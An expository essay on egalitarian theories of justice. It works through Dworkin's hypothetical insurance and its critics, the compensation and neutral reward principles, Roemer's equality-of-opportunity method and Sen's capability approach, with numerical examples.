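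Dworkin still thought the resulting guarantee would be well above the benefits Britain and the United States paid in 1981. He also thought that buyers would prefer premiums that take a larger percentage of income as income rises, which would justify a steeply progressive tax. Course notes from Pomona College dispute that buyers would prefer such premiums. Because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, buyers may have reason to agree to pay more pounds when they are rich, but not necessarily a higher percentage. For example, someone who pays £2,000 on an income of £20,000 and £4,000 on an income of £80,000 pays more when richer, though the rate falls from 10% to 5%.

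The notes also describe an inconsistency in Dworkin's scheme. If the aim is to correct for talent, the tax should depend on what people could earn, not on what they do earn. Dworkin avoids this for premiums because it would bring back the slavery of the talented, but he uses potential earnings for payouts, and claimants have to prove that they could not earn more.

Brown argues that this is unfair to people with modest talents. In his example, Jane and John have both insured for an income at the 30th percentile, which is just enough for a decent life. Jane could earn at the 80th percentile. If she takes an easier job or works part-time, her premium falls from 75% of her income to as little as 25%, and she still lives decently. John can reach the 30th percentile only by working as hard as he can at the job that pays him best. If he takes a job he likes better, he drops below a decent standard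 of living and the insurer pays nothing, because he could have earned more.

Brown thinks that many buyers would pay extra for a policy based on actual earnings. It would give them more choice of work and spare them from having to prove their lack of ability, which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls shameful revelation. When Brown put his examples to Dworkin at a symposium in London in 2001, Dworkin replied that if people would on average prefer such a policy, equality of resources requires it. This was consistent, but it means that the buyers' preferences determine what justice requires, whatever those preferences are.

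### Andrea and Bob

The economist John Roemer showed in 1985 that the buyers might prefer a perverse outcome. Roemer and Trannoy illustrate this with two people, Andrea and Bob. Bob has a handicap that makes him half as good as Andrea at turning wealth into welfare. If Andrea has wealth $a$ and Bob has wealth $b$, her welfare is $\sqrt{a}$ and his is $\sqrt{b/2}$. Because of the square root, each extra unit of wealth adds less welfare than the one before, so both dislike risk. Suppose there are 90 units of wealth in total, and each person would have 45 without insurance.

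Before birth, two souls called Alpha and Beta each have an even chance of becoming Andrea or Bob. They insure by trading promises, such as "I will pay you 15 units if I become Bob, and you will pay me 15 if I become Andrea." Both outcomes are equally likely and total wealth is the same in each, so a promise of one unit costs the same whichever outcome triggers it. Each soul can therefore plan for any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 90, and chooses the pair with the highest expected welfare:

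$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{b/2}$$

At the best pair, one more unit would add the same welfare in either life. Otherwise, the soul would gain by moving wealth to the life where it adds more. This gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{a}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2b}}$$

so $a = 2b$. Andrea gets 60 and Bob gets 30. Both souls want this, so their promises match and the market clears. The result would be the same whatever the starting division of the 90 units.

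| Division | Andrea's wealth | Bob's wealth | Andrea's welfare | Bob's welfare | Expected welfare of each soul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 60 | 30 | 7.75 | 3.87 | 5.81 |
| Equal wealth | 45 | 45 | 6.71 | 4.74 | 5.73 |
| Equal welfare | 30 | 60 | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

Equal welfare would require giving Bob 60 and Andrea 30, but insurance gives Bob 30 and Andrea 60. Bob was already worse off because of his handicap, and the insurance takes 15 units from him. The souls agree to this because wealth does more good in Andrea's life, and they aren't cautious enough to give up that gain to protect themselves in case they become Bob.

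More cautious souls would choose differently. Economists often measure caution by a number $g$, called constant relative risk aversion, using the welfare function $W^{1-g}/(1-g)$, or $\log W$ when $g = 1$. A higher $g$ means more caution, and the square root corresponds to $g = 1/2$. The best pair now satisfies

$$a^{-g} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b}{2}\right)^{-g}$$

and rearranging gives the ratio of Bob's wealth to Andrea's:

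$$\frac{b}{a} = 2^{(g-1)/g}$$

When $g = 1$, the exponent is zero and the two split the wealth equally. Bob gets more than Andrea only when $g$ is greater than 1. At $g = 1/4$ he gets only 10 of the 90 units, and at $g = 2$ he gets about 53. As $g$ grows, his wealth approaches 60 but never reaches it, so insurance never quite makes Bob and Andrea equal in welfare.

Many people may well be cautious enough to favour Bob. But Roemer and Trannoy think a theory of equality should compensate him whatever people's attitude to risk. When Roemer's example came up at a conference in Halifax in 1985, Dworkin answered that he would not use insurance in cases where it produced such a "pathological" result. Roemer and Trannoy doubt that this can work, because someone would have to specify in advance which cases are acceptable. The answer is also hard to reconcile with what Dworkin later told Brown, because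 if insurance defines what people are owed, he can't reject its results for giving them the wrong amount.

The result depends on the kind of handicap Bob has. Suppose instead that he must spend 30 units on equipment, but any money beyond that does him as much good as it does Andrea. His welfare is then $\sqrt{b-30}$, and the souls choose 60 for Bob and 30 for Andrea, which fully compensates him. Any risk-averse souls would choose the same split. Insurance therefore works well for the extra costs of a disability, such as a wheelchair or a carer, but it can fail when a condition reduces how much good money does, as severe depression might.

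### Why insurance fails Bob

Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, shows that the example reflects a general feature of insurance. Even a perfect insurance market treats people who are identical beforehand as a utilitarian would, meaning that it gives them the greatest total welfare regardless of how that welfare is distributed. Leaving out the technical conditions, he reasons as follows:

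1. A perfect insurance market leaves no trade that would improve one person's prospects without harming someone else's.
2. People with the same tastes, wealth and risks also have the same prospects. By symmetry, the market must then maximise the sum of their expected welfare.
3. Expected welfare is an average over possible outcomes, so the market can maximise this sum only by maximising the group's total welfare in each outcome.

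Andrea's 60 and Bob's 30 are what a utilitarian would choose, since no other division of the 90 units gives a larger total of welfare. Sen and others had long complained that utilitarianism neglects people whose handicaps make them worse at turning money into welfare. Dworkin meant his insurance as an alternative to theories based on welfare, but it has the same fault.

Fleurbaey accepts insurance against fire and theft because a payment can replace what was lost. He does not trust it for injuries, or for lack of talent, which makes earning a given income more of a burden. In these cases, he thinks people choosing insurance beforehand are too willing to leave themselves badly off in the outcome where they would get less out of money.

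Fleurbaey also rejects the idea that people should answer for their luck, even when they chose to take a risk. Dworkin calls this kind of luck option luck, and defends holding people responsible for it by saying that some people prefer a risky life, just as some prefer chocolate. Fleurbaey replies that people can be responsible for a taste for risk, but hardly any gambler likes losing. His example is a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a while to feel the wind, has an accident and needs a very expensive operation. The motorcyclist chose to ride without a helmet, but he did not choose to crash, and most riders who do the same get home safely.

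This doesn't mean a government has to compensate every gambler. Fleurbaey recognises that sharing out the winnings would in effect ban small bets, and that people can value the excitement of a risky life. He argues that these are reasons to let people take risks, but that they don't show the losers deserve to lose.

This stems from a disagreement about when to judge a distribution. Dworkin judges it beforehand, by the prospects people face, while Fleurbaey judges it afterwards, by how they fare. Fleurbaey imagines an observer who knows in advance who will be unlucky. To this observer, a future loser who buys too little insurance acts against their own interests out of ignorance. We don't know who the losers will be, but we often know roughly how many there will be and how badly off, and Fleurbaey thinks that is enough for us to judge as the observer would. He would replace insurance with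 the criteria of conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence, which start from people's actual situations.

He allows one defence of ordinary insurance. People live with their decisions for years before they know how things will turn out, and being able to decide for themselves may make those years better. This defence doesn't apply to Dworkin's imaginary policy, because nobody lives before birth to enjoy the prospects it would have given them.

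Dworkin would give everyone the average cover, so two people with the same disability and the same resources would receive the same amount. Fleurbaey seems to miss this when he objects that they could receive different amounts because they would have insured differently. But averaging ignores the separateness of persons, as Fleurbaey had pointed out in an earlier article that Brown cites, since each person's benefit depends on what other people would have chosen.

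### Dworkin's defence

Dworkin wants insurance to equalise people's position in the face of risk, before anyone knows how things will turn out, rather than their welfare. *How Much Redistribution Should There Be?* (Markovits, 2003) quotes his statement that the aim is only to "mitigate" bad brute luck, not to eliminate its consequences. On this view, Bob has no complaint merely because Andrea ends up with more welfare. Whether he has one depends on what insurance the average buyer would have bought.

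Dworkin supports the test with three versions of a story in which some people will develop a disabling disease at 40. In the first the disease strikes at random, and in the second it depends on people's genes, but in both everyone faces the same known risk and can buy insurance. He thinks it would be fair in these cases for each person to decide how much cover to buy. In the third, everyone already knows who will fall ill, so nobody can insure. He thinks the people who fall ill in that version should get what they would probably have had in the other two.

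An alternative is for the state to keep transferring money until no disabled person would prefer anyone else's situation. Williams and Otsuka disagree about whether equality of resources requires this. Otsuka says it does, because someone who goes blind with only partial insurance still has fewer resources than a sighted person, through no choice of their own. He accepts that equality would mean "mutually shared misery" where no affordable payment makes up for a disability. This troubles him less than it would Dworkin, because he thinks other values can outweigh equality.

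Williams replies that such a policy is itself a form of compulsory insurance, with very high cover and a ruinous premium. He compares it to auctioning land only in plots big enough for a stadium when some bidders just want a tennis court. If Dworkin was right to let the survivors divide the lots as finely as they liked, he has the same reason to let people choose how much protection to pay for.

Otsuka also imagines that scientists discover a cheap cure for a terrible illness that insurance could previously do little about. He thinks the cure clearly brings society closer to equality of resources. Dworkin disagrees, because people had an equal chance to insure both before and after. Williams tries to reconcile them by distinguishing two kinds of judgement about justice. The first is about how people should act given the facts they can't change, and a society without the cure need not have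 treated anyone unjustly in this sense. The second is about how good a state of affairs is in itself, which the cure may well improve. Williams thinks Dworkin's theory is about the first kind. This reading makes the theory consistent, but it implies that equal resources in Dworkin's sense can leave out something many egalitarians care about.

Another difficulty is that the insurance buyers' consent is only imaginary. Williams (2013) argues in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice* that choice can sometimes make an inequality just, but Bob never chose anything. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) objects that if someone never had the option to insure, imagining a policy does not turn their brute luck into option luck. Hyams, in *When do Risky Choices Justify Inequality?*, defends a role for hypothetical choices alongside real ones, arguing that theories relying only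 on real choices cannot account for common intuitions about fairness. Dworkin can also reply that a government has to set disability benefits at some level, and that what people would pay to protect themselves is a less arbitrary guide than most.

The Pomona notes also raise the worry that the average policy might not pay enough for a disabled person's housing, food and clothing. Dworkin expects buyers to be prudent enough to insure for these things, and he may be right. But if they were not, the insurance test by itself would give the disabled person no claim to more than the average policy pays.

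## Separating what people choose from what they do not

Dworkin wanted people's shares to depend on their ambitions but not on their endowments, and he relied on hypothetical insurance to achieve this. Economists have also studied the aim directly and found that it combines two demands, which Marc Fleurbaey distinguished in *Equality and responsibility* (1995).

The compensation and neutral reward principles both depend on separating circumstances, the traits people are not responsible for, such as a disability or family background, from responsibility traits, whose consequences they should bear, such as effort or ambition. The compensation principle requires that people who differ only in circumstances end up equally well off. The neutral reward principle requires that people who differ only in responsibility traits receive equal resources, so that the government neither favours nor penalises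 anyone for working hard or wanting a particular kind of life. Hypothetical insurance can violate the compensation principle. Andrea and Bob differ only in Bob's handicap, but he still ends up worse off under the insurance scheme.

### When both principles can hold

Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Compensation and Responsibility*, imagine a population in which half the people come from a poor background and half from a rich one, and half of each group work hard. Let $y$ be a person's background, which is 1 if poor and 3 if rich, and let $z$ be their effort, which is also 1 or 3. The government has 4 units of resources per person to hand out, and someone who receives $x$ units has welfare

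$$u = (x+y)z$$

Policy A gives 5 units to everyone from a poor background and 3 to everyone from a rich one. Then $x+y$ is 6 for everybody, and welfare is 6 for people who make little effort and 18 for people who work hard. Welfare does not depend on background, and what the government gives does not depend on effort, so policy A satisfies both principles.

Compensation alone would also allow policy B, which gives hard workers 8 units if they come from a poor background and 6 if they come from a rich one, and gives everyone else 2 units if poor and 0 if rich. Welfare is then 3 at low effort and 27 at high effort, whatever a person's background. Average welfare rises from 12 to 15 because hard workers get more out of each unit, so a utilitarian would prefer policy B. Neutral reward rules it out because hard workers get 6 units more than other people from the same background.

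### Why the principles conflict

Fleurbaey and Maniquet then change the welfare function to

$$u = xz + y$$

Effort now increases what a person gets out of resources but not what they get out of their background. No policy that gives something to everyone can satisfy both principles:

1. Under neutral reward, people from the same background receive the same amount. The gap between what poor and rich backgrounds receive must therefore be the same at both levels of effort.
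2. At low effort, compensation requires $x_{\text{poor}} + 1 = x_{\text{rich}} + 3$, which makes the gap 2.
3. At high effort, compensation requires $3x_{\text{poor}} + 1 = 3x_{\text{rich}} + 3$, which makes the gap 2/3.

A larger budget would not help, because the proof doesn't depend on how much there is to hand out.

Dworkin's envy test has the same problem. If people compare resources and circumstances together, any division that passes the test satisfies both principles. Two people with the same responsibility traits rank every combination of resources and circumstances in the same way, so if neither prefers the other's combination, they are equally well off. Two people with the same circumstances differ only in resources, so if neither prefers the other's position, they have equal amounts. Therefore no division can pass the test in this example, just as no efficient division could pass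 it for Adrian and Claude except one that made Claude work for nothing.

The government could give up either principle:

| Background and effort | Resources under full compensation | Welfare | Resources under neutral reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, low effort | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Rich, low effort | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Poor, high effort | 4.33 | 14 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Rich, high effort | 3.67 | 14 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

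Full compensation gives more to people from a poor background who make little effort than to those from the same background who work hard. Because they make little effort, they benefit less from resources and need more to catch up with the rich. If they are responsible for that low effort, it is odd to pay them extra for it. The objection is equally strong if $z$ represents a taste, so that some people care more about resources and others more about background. The government would then accept two different valuations of the same disadvantage and pay more to the people who mind it more.

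But neutral reward can also seem unfair. Suppose that $u = x + yz$, where $y$ is an hourly wage, $z$ is hours of work and $u$ is income. One neutral policy gives 6 units to everyone with a low wage and 2 to everyone with a high wage. Among people who work long hours, those on the low wage then have an income of 9 and those on the high wage have 11. The low-paid workers get less for each extra hour through no fault of their own, and a payment that ignores their hours can't make up for that. In this case compensation seems fairer than neutral reward.

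### Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence

Economists have developed two standard compromises, each of which keeps one principle in full and part of the other.

Conditional equality sets a reference level of the responsibility traits, $\tilde z$. It equalises $u(x_i, y_i, \tilde z)$, which is how well off each person would be with their actual resources $x_i$ and circumstances $y_i$ if they had those traits. This keeps neutral reward, because a person's actual effort never enters the calculation. It guarantees compensation only among people who have the reference traits.

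Egalitarian equivalence starts by choosing reference circumstances, $\tilde y$. For each person, it finds the amount of resources $\hat x_i$ that would make them as well off in those circumstances as they are now:

$$u(x_i, y_i, z_i) = u(\hat x_i, \tilde y, z_i)$$

It then equalises $\hat x_i$. This satisfies compensation, because people with the same responsibility traits and the same $\hat x_i$ must have the same welfare. It guarantees neutral reward only among people who are actually in the reference circumstances.

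The two policies in the table are examples of these compromises. The neutral policy is conditional equality with a reference effort of 2, because everybody would have a welfare of 10 at that effort. The fully compensating policy is egalitarian equivalence with a reference background of 2, because everyone is as well off as they would be with that background and 4 units of resources.

Neither compromise requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, a comparison Dworkin also wanted to avoid. Conditional equality judges everyone's position by a single set of preferences, and egalitarian equivalence compares each person only with themselves in other circumstances. Fleurbaey and Maniquet also show that conditional equality is less arbitrary than it may look, because with a fixed reference it is the only rule that always selects a single division, ignores people's responsibility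 traits, and makes everyone as equal as possible when they all have the reference traits.

The choice of reference can matter a great deal, though, as an example from Fleurbaey shows. Suppose that 40% of people inherit a sum $B$ and the rest inherit nothing. Half of each group are cautious and keep whatever money they have. The other half are entrepreneurs who invest it, and three-quarters of them double their money while the rest lose everything. The government first shares out the inheritances so that everyone starts with $0.4B$. After the investments, it can redistribute again:

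| Rule | Cautious (1/2 of people) | Lucky entrepreneurs (3/8) | Unlucky entrepreneurs (1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional equality, cautious reference | 0.4B | 0.8B | 0 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, average luck | 0.4B | 0.6B | 0.6B |
| Egalitarian equivalence, best luck | 0.33B | 0.67B | 0.67B |
| Egalitarian equivalence, worst luck | B | 0 | 0 |

Fleurbaey treats luck as a circumstance. Even so, conditional equality leaves the unlucky entrepreneurs with nothing, because they would have had $0.4B$ like everyone else if they had been cautious. This matches the result of Dworkin's treatment of option luck without holding anybody responsible for losing. Egalitarian equivalence with average luck makes entrepreneurs bear the average result of investing, but not their own bad luck. Roemer and Trannoy object, much as Dworkin did, that sharing out the results defeats the purpose of gambling.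 Fleurbaey would make an exception for people who are glad to have played even after they lose.

He considers cautious people the natural reference for conditional equality, because using risk-lovers would force cautious people to bear risks they had tried to avoid. For egalitarian equivalence, average luck seems the most sensible reference, and worst luck is absurd. But the compensation principle doesn't rule out the worst-luck version, because that version treats all entrepreneurs alike. The choice of reference therefore has to rest on other grounds.

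### Roemer's types and ranks

Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence can both treat effort as a responsibility trait without asking where it came from. Roemer's method is designed for cases where people's backgrounds influence how much effort they make. It works towards a specific objective, such as income or life expectancy, in four steps:

1. Sort people into types, so that everyone in a type has the same circumstances.
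2. Rank the people in each type by effort. A person's rank within their type, $\pi$, counts as their degree of effort.
3. For each policy, compare people of equal rank across types, and note the outcome of whichever type does worst at that rank.
4. Choose the policy with the highest average of these worst outcomes.

If $v^t(\pi,\varphi)$ is the outcome for people of type $t$ and rank $\pi$ under policy $\varphi$, the rule is

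$$\max_{\varphi} \int_0^1 \min_t v^t(\pi,\varphi)\,d\pi$$

The method uses ranks because nobody is responsible for how effort is distributed among people of their type. In an example from Roemer and Trannoy, effort is how healthily people live. Poor people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and rich people's from 0.5 to 1.5. A poor person who scores 0.8 has done better than 80% of poor people, so the method compares them with a rich person who scores 1.3. A rich person who scores 0.8 has done better than only 30% of rich people.

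In this example, a quarter of the population is poor, and the health ministry has $3,000 per person to spend. Anyone can get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis. Under Roemer's rule, which aims to equalise opportunities for a long life, the ministry would spend $686 on each case of cancer and $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis. A utilitarian ministry, which maximises average life expectancy, would spend $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. Roemer's rule reduces the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor people of the same rank to less than a year. Hospitals can apply it using only a diagnosis, without asking patients about their background or habits.

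The method counts every difference within a type as effort. If the ministry leaves out a circumstance that matters, such as a genetic condition, it will wrongly hold people responsible for the effects. Roemer and Trannoy therefore regard such measurements as a lower bound on how unequal opportunities are.

Roemer's rule does not include neutral reward. If everyone belonged to one type, it would maximise the average outcome, even if that meant giving more resources to people who work hard, as in policy B. Roemer and Trannoy say they have no theory of how much effort deserves, and doubt that there is always a neutral way to reward it. Leaving people to the market, for instance, is not clearly neutral, because markets depend on property rights that the state enforces. This objection is good when the question is how to organise a whole economy, but weaker when a government is dividing a fixed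 sum of money, because equal amounts are then an obvious starting point.

### Compensation before and after effort

In 1993, Dirk Van de gaer proposed another way to equalise opportunities, which compares the prospects of whole types before anyone has made an effort. Under his rule, the best policy is the one that gives the worst-off type the highest average outcome. The rule takes the average over ranks before finding the worst-off type, reversing the order of these steps in Roemer's calculation.

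The two rules agree if one type does worst at every rank, but otherwise they can disagree. Suppose there are two types and two ranks of effort. Under one policy, the first type gets 10 at the low rank and 30 at the high rank, and the second type gets 20 at both. Under another policy, everyone gets 16 at the low rank and 20 at the high rank. The first policy is better under Van de gaer's rule, because both types average 20, compared with 18 under the second policy. The second is better under Roemer's rule, because the worst outcomes at the two ranks average 18, compared with 15 under the first.

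Fleurbaey and Peragine, in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity* (2013), proved that more careful definitions cannot remove this disagreement. After-effort compensation requires the government to reduce inequality between people who make the same effort in different circumstances. Their version of before-effort compensation applies only when one type has better circumstances than another and also receives more resources at every level of effort. In that case, taking from someone in the better-off type and giving to someone in the worse-off type counts as an improvement. Even this weak requirement conflicts with after-effort compensation.

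Their proof can be illustrated with the welfare function $xz+y$. Four people, K, L, M and N, belong to different types, and at first everyone in a type gets the same resources. The government then considers moving 0.05 units from L to K and from N to M:

| Person | Background | Effort | Resources | Welfare before | Welfare after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 13.15 |
| L | 1.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.35 |
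| M | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6.05 |
| N | 3.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 12.65 |

L's type has a better background than K's and gets more resources whatever its members do. N's type has the same advantages over M's. On the before-effort view, the transfers from L to K and from N to M are therefore both improvements. But they also widen the gap between K and N, who both work hard, because K was already ahead, and between L and M, who both make little effort, because L was already behind. On the after-effort view, the transfers therefore make things worse.

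Fleurbaey and Peragine found that before-effort compensation is compatible with neutral reward, unlike after-effort compensation. They still think after-effort compensation should take priority, because people usually consider opportunities equal only when those who make the same effort do equally well. "Before" and "after" here refer to effort. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that this distinction differs from the one that divided Dworkin and Fleurbaey over insurance, which concerns when uncertainty is resolved.

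Later work has looked for consistent ways to combine compensation and reward. *Equality and responsibility* (Bosmans and Öztürk, 2021) studies how to redistribute income when the government applies both from the same point of view. Suppose Pat has a poor background and earns 10. Quinn makes the same effort but has a better background and earns 20. Rose has Quinn's background, works harder and earns 30.

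- On the after-effort view, Pat and Quinn get 15 each and Rose keeps 30. People who make the same effort have equal incomes, and each effort group gains or loses nothing on average.
- On the before-effort view, Pat gets 20, Quinn 15 and Rose 25. Each background group has an average income of 20, and Quinn and Rose pay the same tax of 5.

Bosmans and Öztürk prove that each pair of requirements leads to exactly one method of redistribution. The after-effort method can satisfy neutral reward only on average, a weakening that Alain Trannoy had proposed in *Les théories de l'égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer* (2017). The before-effort method has a more awkward result. It leaves Quinn poorer than Pat after the same effort, because Rose's hard work raises the average for Quinn's background. One remedy is to compare group averages only when effort is distributed the same way in each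 group, but real groups will seldom meet that condition.

Averages are easier to estimate than individual effort, however, and the before-effort view continues to attract economists. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, derive a measure that combines the prospects of every type:

$$V = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \sum_s q_s e^{-\theta U_s}$$

Here $q_s$ is the share of people in type $s$, $U_s$ is the average logarithm of that type's income, and $\theta$ is how much the government dislikes unequal opportunities. In their example, 20% of people have rich parents and a 90% chance of earning $2 instead of $1, while everyone else has a 40% chance. If $\theta$ is close to zero, this situation is about as good as everyone having $1.41 for certain. As $\theta$ rises, the figure falls towards $1.32, the value of the poorer group's prospects. If everyone had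 the same 50% chance, the figure would be $1.41 whatever the value of $\theta$.

When Wienand and colleagues applied the measure to the United States, its rankings of generations and regions depended heavily on $\theta$. Income was much more closely tied to parents' income for people born in the 1960s than for those born in the 1950s, but with a low, still plausible value of $\theta$, social welfare did not fall correspondingly. Clear rankings were rare, so even people who accept the measure could disagree about which society is better.

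### Where responsibility begins

All these methods require someone to decide which traits are circumstances, and that decision can reverse who gets more. In the first example, where welfare is $(x+y)z$, policy A gives 5 units to a hard worker from a poor background and 3 to someone from a rich background who makes little effort. If effort is a circumstance too, compensation requires equal welfare, which is 9 each with the resources available. The hard worker then gets 2 units and the other person gets 6.

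*Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism* (2024) observes that there are several competing theories of where to draw this line. Dworkin holds people responsible for preferences they identify with, even if they did not choose them, but not for cravings they would rather not have. According to Roemer and Trannoy, Cohen thinks this holds people responsible for too much. Suppose a child grows up poor, struggles at an underfunded school and comes to dislike education. As an adult, he endorses this attitude and earns little because of it. Dworkin would presumably hold him responsible for his low income, but Cohen would not, because the attitude came from a lack of resources in childhood. Cohen also thinks that someone who craves expensive food because of a brain injury would deserve compensation.

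Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, agrees that endorsing a preference is not enough. He imagines two poor tribes that receive the same government subsidy. One uses peyote in its religious ceremonies, and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote suddenly rose, the first tribe could reasonably ask for a larger subsidy while remaining fully committed to its religion.

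The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had used religion to support the opposite view, since it would seem absurd to demand compensation for a fundamentalist upbringing. Arneson answers with the example of a man who leaves a closed Amish community after losing his faith and has no idea how to live happily in a city. He seems to have a claim to compensation, even if no government could sensibly act on it. Both examples have some force. As Dworkin's view suggests, people may not regard their own religion as a misfortune, but they can still be worse off through no fault of their own when it becomes expensive to practise.

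Arneson would instead hold people responsible only for what they can control. Nobody fully controls how their preferences developed, but people can often change them now, with some difficulty. He argues that this still allows compensating people for tastes that are hard to satisfy, at least until they could become as satisfied as others by adapting. In a 1995 postscript, he adds that people differ in willpower and in their ability to make good choices. He counts opportunities as equal only if everyone could expect the same welfare by being as prudent as it is reasonable to ask of them. A government can help by putting guardrails on cliffs or making people save for old age.

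It is hard to know where control begins. If willpower is partly inborn and effort partly depends on upbringing, people may be responsible for very little. Arneson accepts that if hard determinism is true, so that nobody is ever really responsible, equal opportunity for welfare becomes the same as equality of welfare. Dworkin's view avoids this result because it doesn't depend on how people came to have their ambitions.

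Roemer's ranks partly solve the problem, since they remove average differences in effort between types without requiring anyone to settle the question of free will. But they may remove too much. Suppose members of a religious community work shorter hours because they value prayer. If religion is one of the circumstances that define a type, Roemer's method treats their shorter hours as a disadvantage, whereas on Dworkin's view they are living by their own values and should accept a lower income.

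Fleurbaey and Maniquet leave the question of which traits people are responsible for outside their model, so that either side can use it. Roemer and Trannoy would let each society apply its own view of responsibility. Their approach is practical for a health ministry setting policy, but it can't show that the society's view is right. A society that blamed people for their depression could satisfy its own version of equal opportunity without compensating them.

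## What equality of capability demands

To compensate people for their circumstances, a government needs a measure of how well off they are. Fleurbaey's examples use welfare, and Roemer leaves the choice to whoever applies his method. Sen thought the measure should be what people are able to do and be. His case rests largely on an example from his 1979 lecture, about a disabled person who gets little welfare from money but is content with life.

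### The argument from disability

Suppose Nadia cannot walk, Tom can, and they have £100 a week to share. Nadia gets half as much welfare as Tom from any given income. Sen gives no figures, but we can let Tom's welfare be the square root of his income and Nadia's be half the square root of hers.

As with Andrea and Bob, a utilitarian would favour the person who gets more out of money, giving Tom £80 and Nadia £20. Nadia would then have less money than Tom and also get less out of it. Equal welfare would require giving Nadia £80 and Tom £20. On Rawls's view, her disability entitles her to neither more nor less, so each gets £50 if income is the only primary good at stake.

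Sen then changes one detail, making Nadia as happy as Tom, perhaps because she is cheerful by temperament, expects so little that a rainbow delights her, or believes that her disability is a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life. In our figures, her outlook adds about 3.5 units to her welfare whatever her income, so her welfare equals Tom's when they have £50 each.

| Rule | Nadia's share if she is unhappy | Nadia's share if she is content |
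|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | £20 | £20 |
| Equal welfare | £80 | £50 |
| Equal primary goods | £50 | £50 |

Nadia has to buy a wheelchair out of her share of the money and still can't go anywhere that has steps. If she is content, though, none of these rules gives her more than half. Suppose we think she has a claim to help all the same. Sen concludes that her claim rests on her inability to do something as basic as moving about, because it can't rest on a pound doing more for her than for Tom, on her being less happy than he is, or on her having fewer goods.

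Utilitarianism gives Nadia less than Tom only if an extra pound does less for her than for him. Often it would do more, since a first wheelchair can transform someone's life, and a utilitarian would then favour her. Sen accepts this and claims only that it isn't guaranteed. A utilitarian could also avoid giving Nadia less by choosing a scale of welfare on which her gains count for more. But the scale would then no longer describe how her life goes by her own judgement, and the theory's conclusions would only restate the moral judgements used to choose the scale.

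A defender of equal welfare might say that if Nadia is content, she has no complaint. This is hard to accept if she is content because she thinks she deserves to suffer, but more plausible if she has a good life that she would not exchange for Tom's. Even then she may want a wheelchair, and her contentment would be an odd reason to refuse her one.

Rawls defended primary goods by replying that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen agreed that this can happen, but thought that leaving such cases out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, he also feared that a theory built first for people with normal capacities might exclude disabled people permanently. Rawls's warning makes sense for rare and extreme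 cases, but many people need wheelchairs, and we can recognise that need without special pity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) reports that later philosophers have found the comparison with Rawls more complicated than Sen did, partly because primary goods are only one element in a whole theory of political justice. The example also does not count against Dworkin's view, since he includes physical powers among a person's resources.

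The last step of the argument works by elimination, so it shows that something is missing from the three rules without proving that the missing thing is capability. Sen made this point at the end of the lecture, where he separated his criticism of the other views from his own proposal. He had also pointed out that some claims do not depend on anyone's needs. For example, a woman who does the same work as her male colleagues should get the same pay because the work is the same. Someone could explain Nadia's claim in a similar way, as a complaint against a town that put steps everywhere and ignored the people who can't climb them. That would justify ramps but not help with a steep hill that nobody built, whereas capability explains why she should have both.

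### Functionings, capability sets and conversion factors

Functionings are the states and activities that people achieve, as distinct from the goods that help to achieve them. Cycling, for example, is a functioning, and a bicycle is a good that makes it possible. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings open to them, and they live out one of these combinations.

The combinations matter because options that are available separately may not be available together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent in a society with little public support. She could take a job that pays enough to feed her family, or stay at home and look after her children properly, but she can't do both. Checking each option separately would miss this conflict. A legal right is also not enough to put an option in the set. Someone may have the right to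 vote but be unable to use it because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and they have no transport.

A conversion factor is a personal, social or environmental condition that affects how much functioning a person gets from a resource. A bicycle lets a fit person who learned to ride as a child travel much farther. It helps much less if the person has a physical impairment, is a woman in a society that disapproves of women cycling, or lives where the roads are bad. How a family divides food and health care between males and females also affects how much each member benefits from the household's income.

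Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but is more undernourished than the other because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that the richer person does not have the higher standard of living.

Conversion factors also help explain why it takes more money to escape poverty in a rich country. Adam Smith observed that the clothes and shoes people need to appear in public without shame depend on local custom. In 1984 a British minister, Rhodes Boyson, told Parliament that Americans on the poverty line earned more than 50 times the average income in India. He suggested that people who earn more like to believe in poverty so that they can be pleased it isn't theirs. Sen replied that no such theory was needed, because visiting friends and following what other people are talking about may be the same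 capabilities everywhere, but they take more money where most people have cars and televisions.

### Options and achievements

A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, but the one who is fasting could eat. A measure of nourishment alone would not distinguish between them, so Sen holds that we have to consider people's options as well as what they achieve.

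Options deserve weight for other reasons too. A government that equalised functionings would have to press everyone towards the same way of life, including people who fast for their religion. Equalising capability lets people choose differently and bear the results, which fits the idea that they should answer for their ambitions but not for their circumstances. However, the number of options is a poor measure of freedom, because a tenth brand of washing powder adds far less freedom than a vote in a democratic election, even though each adds one option.

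Achievements sometimes matter more than opportunities. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, says that all capability theorists look mainly at functionings, or what people achieve, for infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. For example, having food available would hardly excuse a nursery for leaving a baby hungry.

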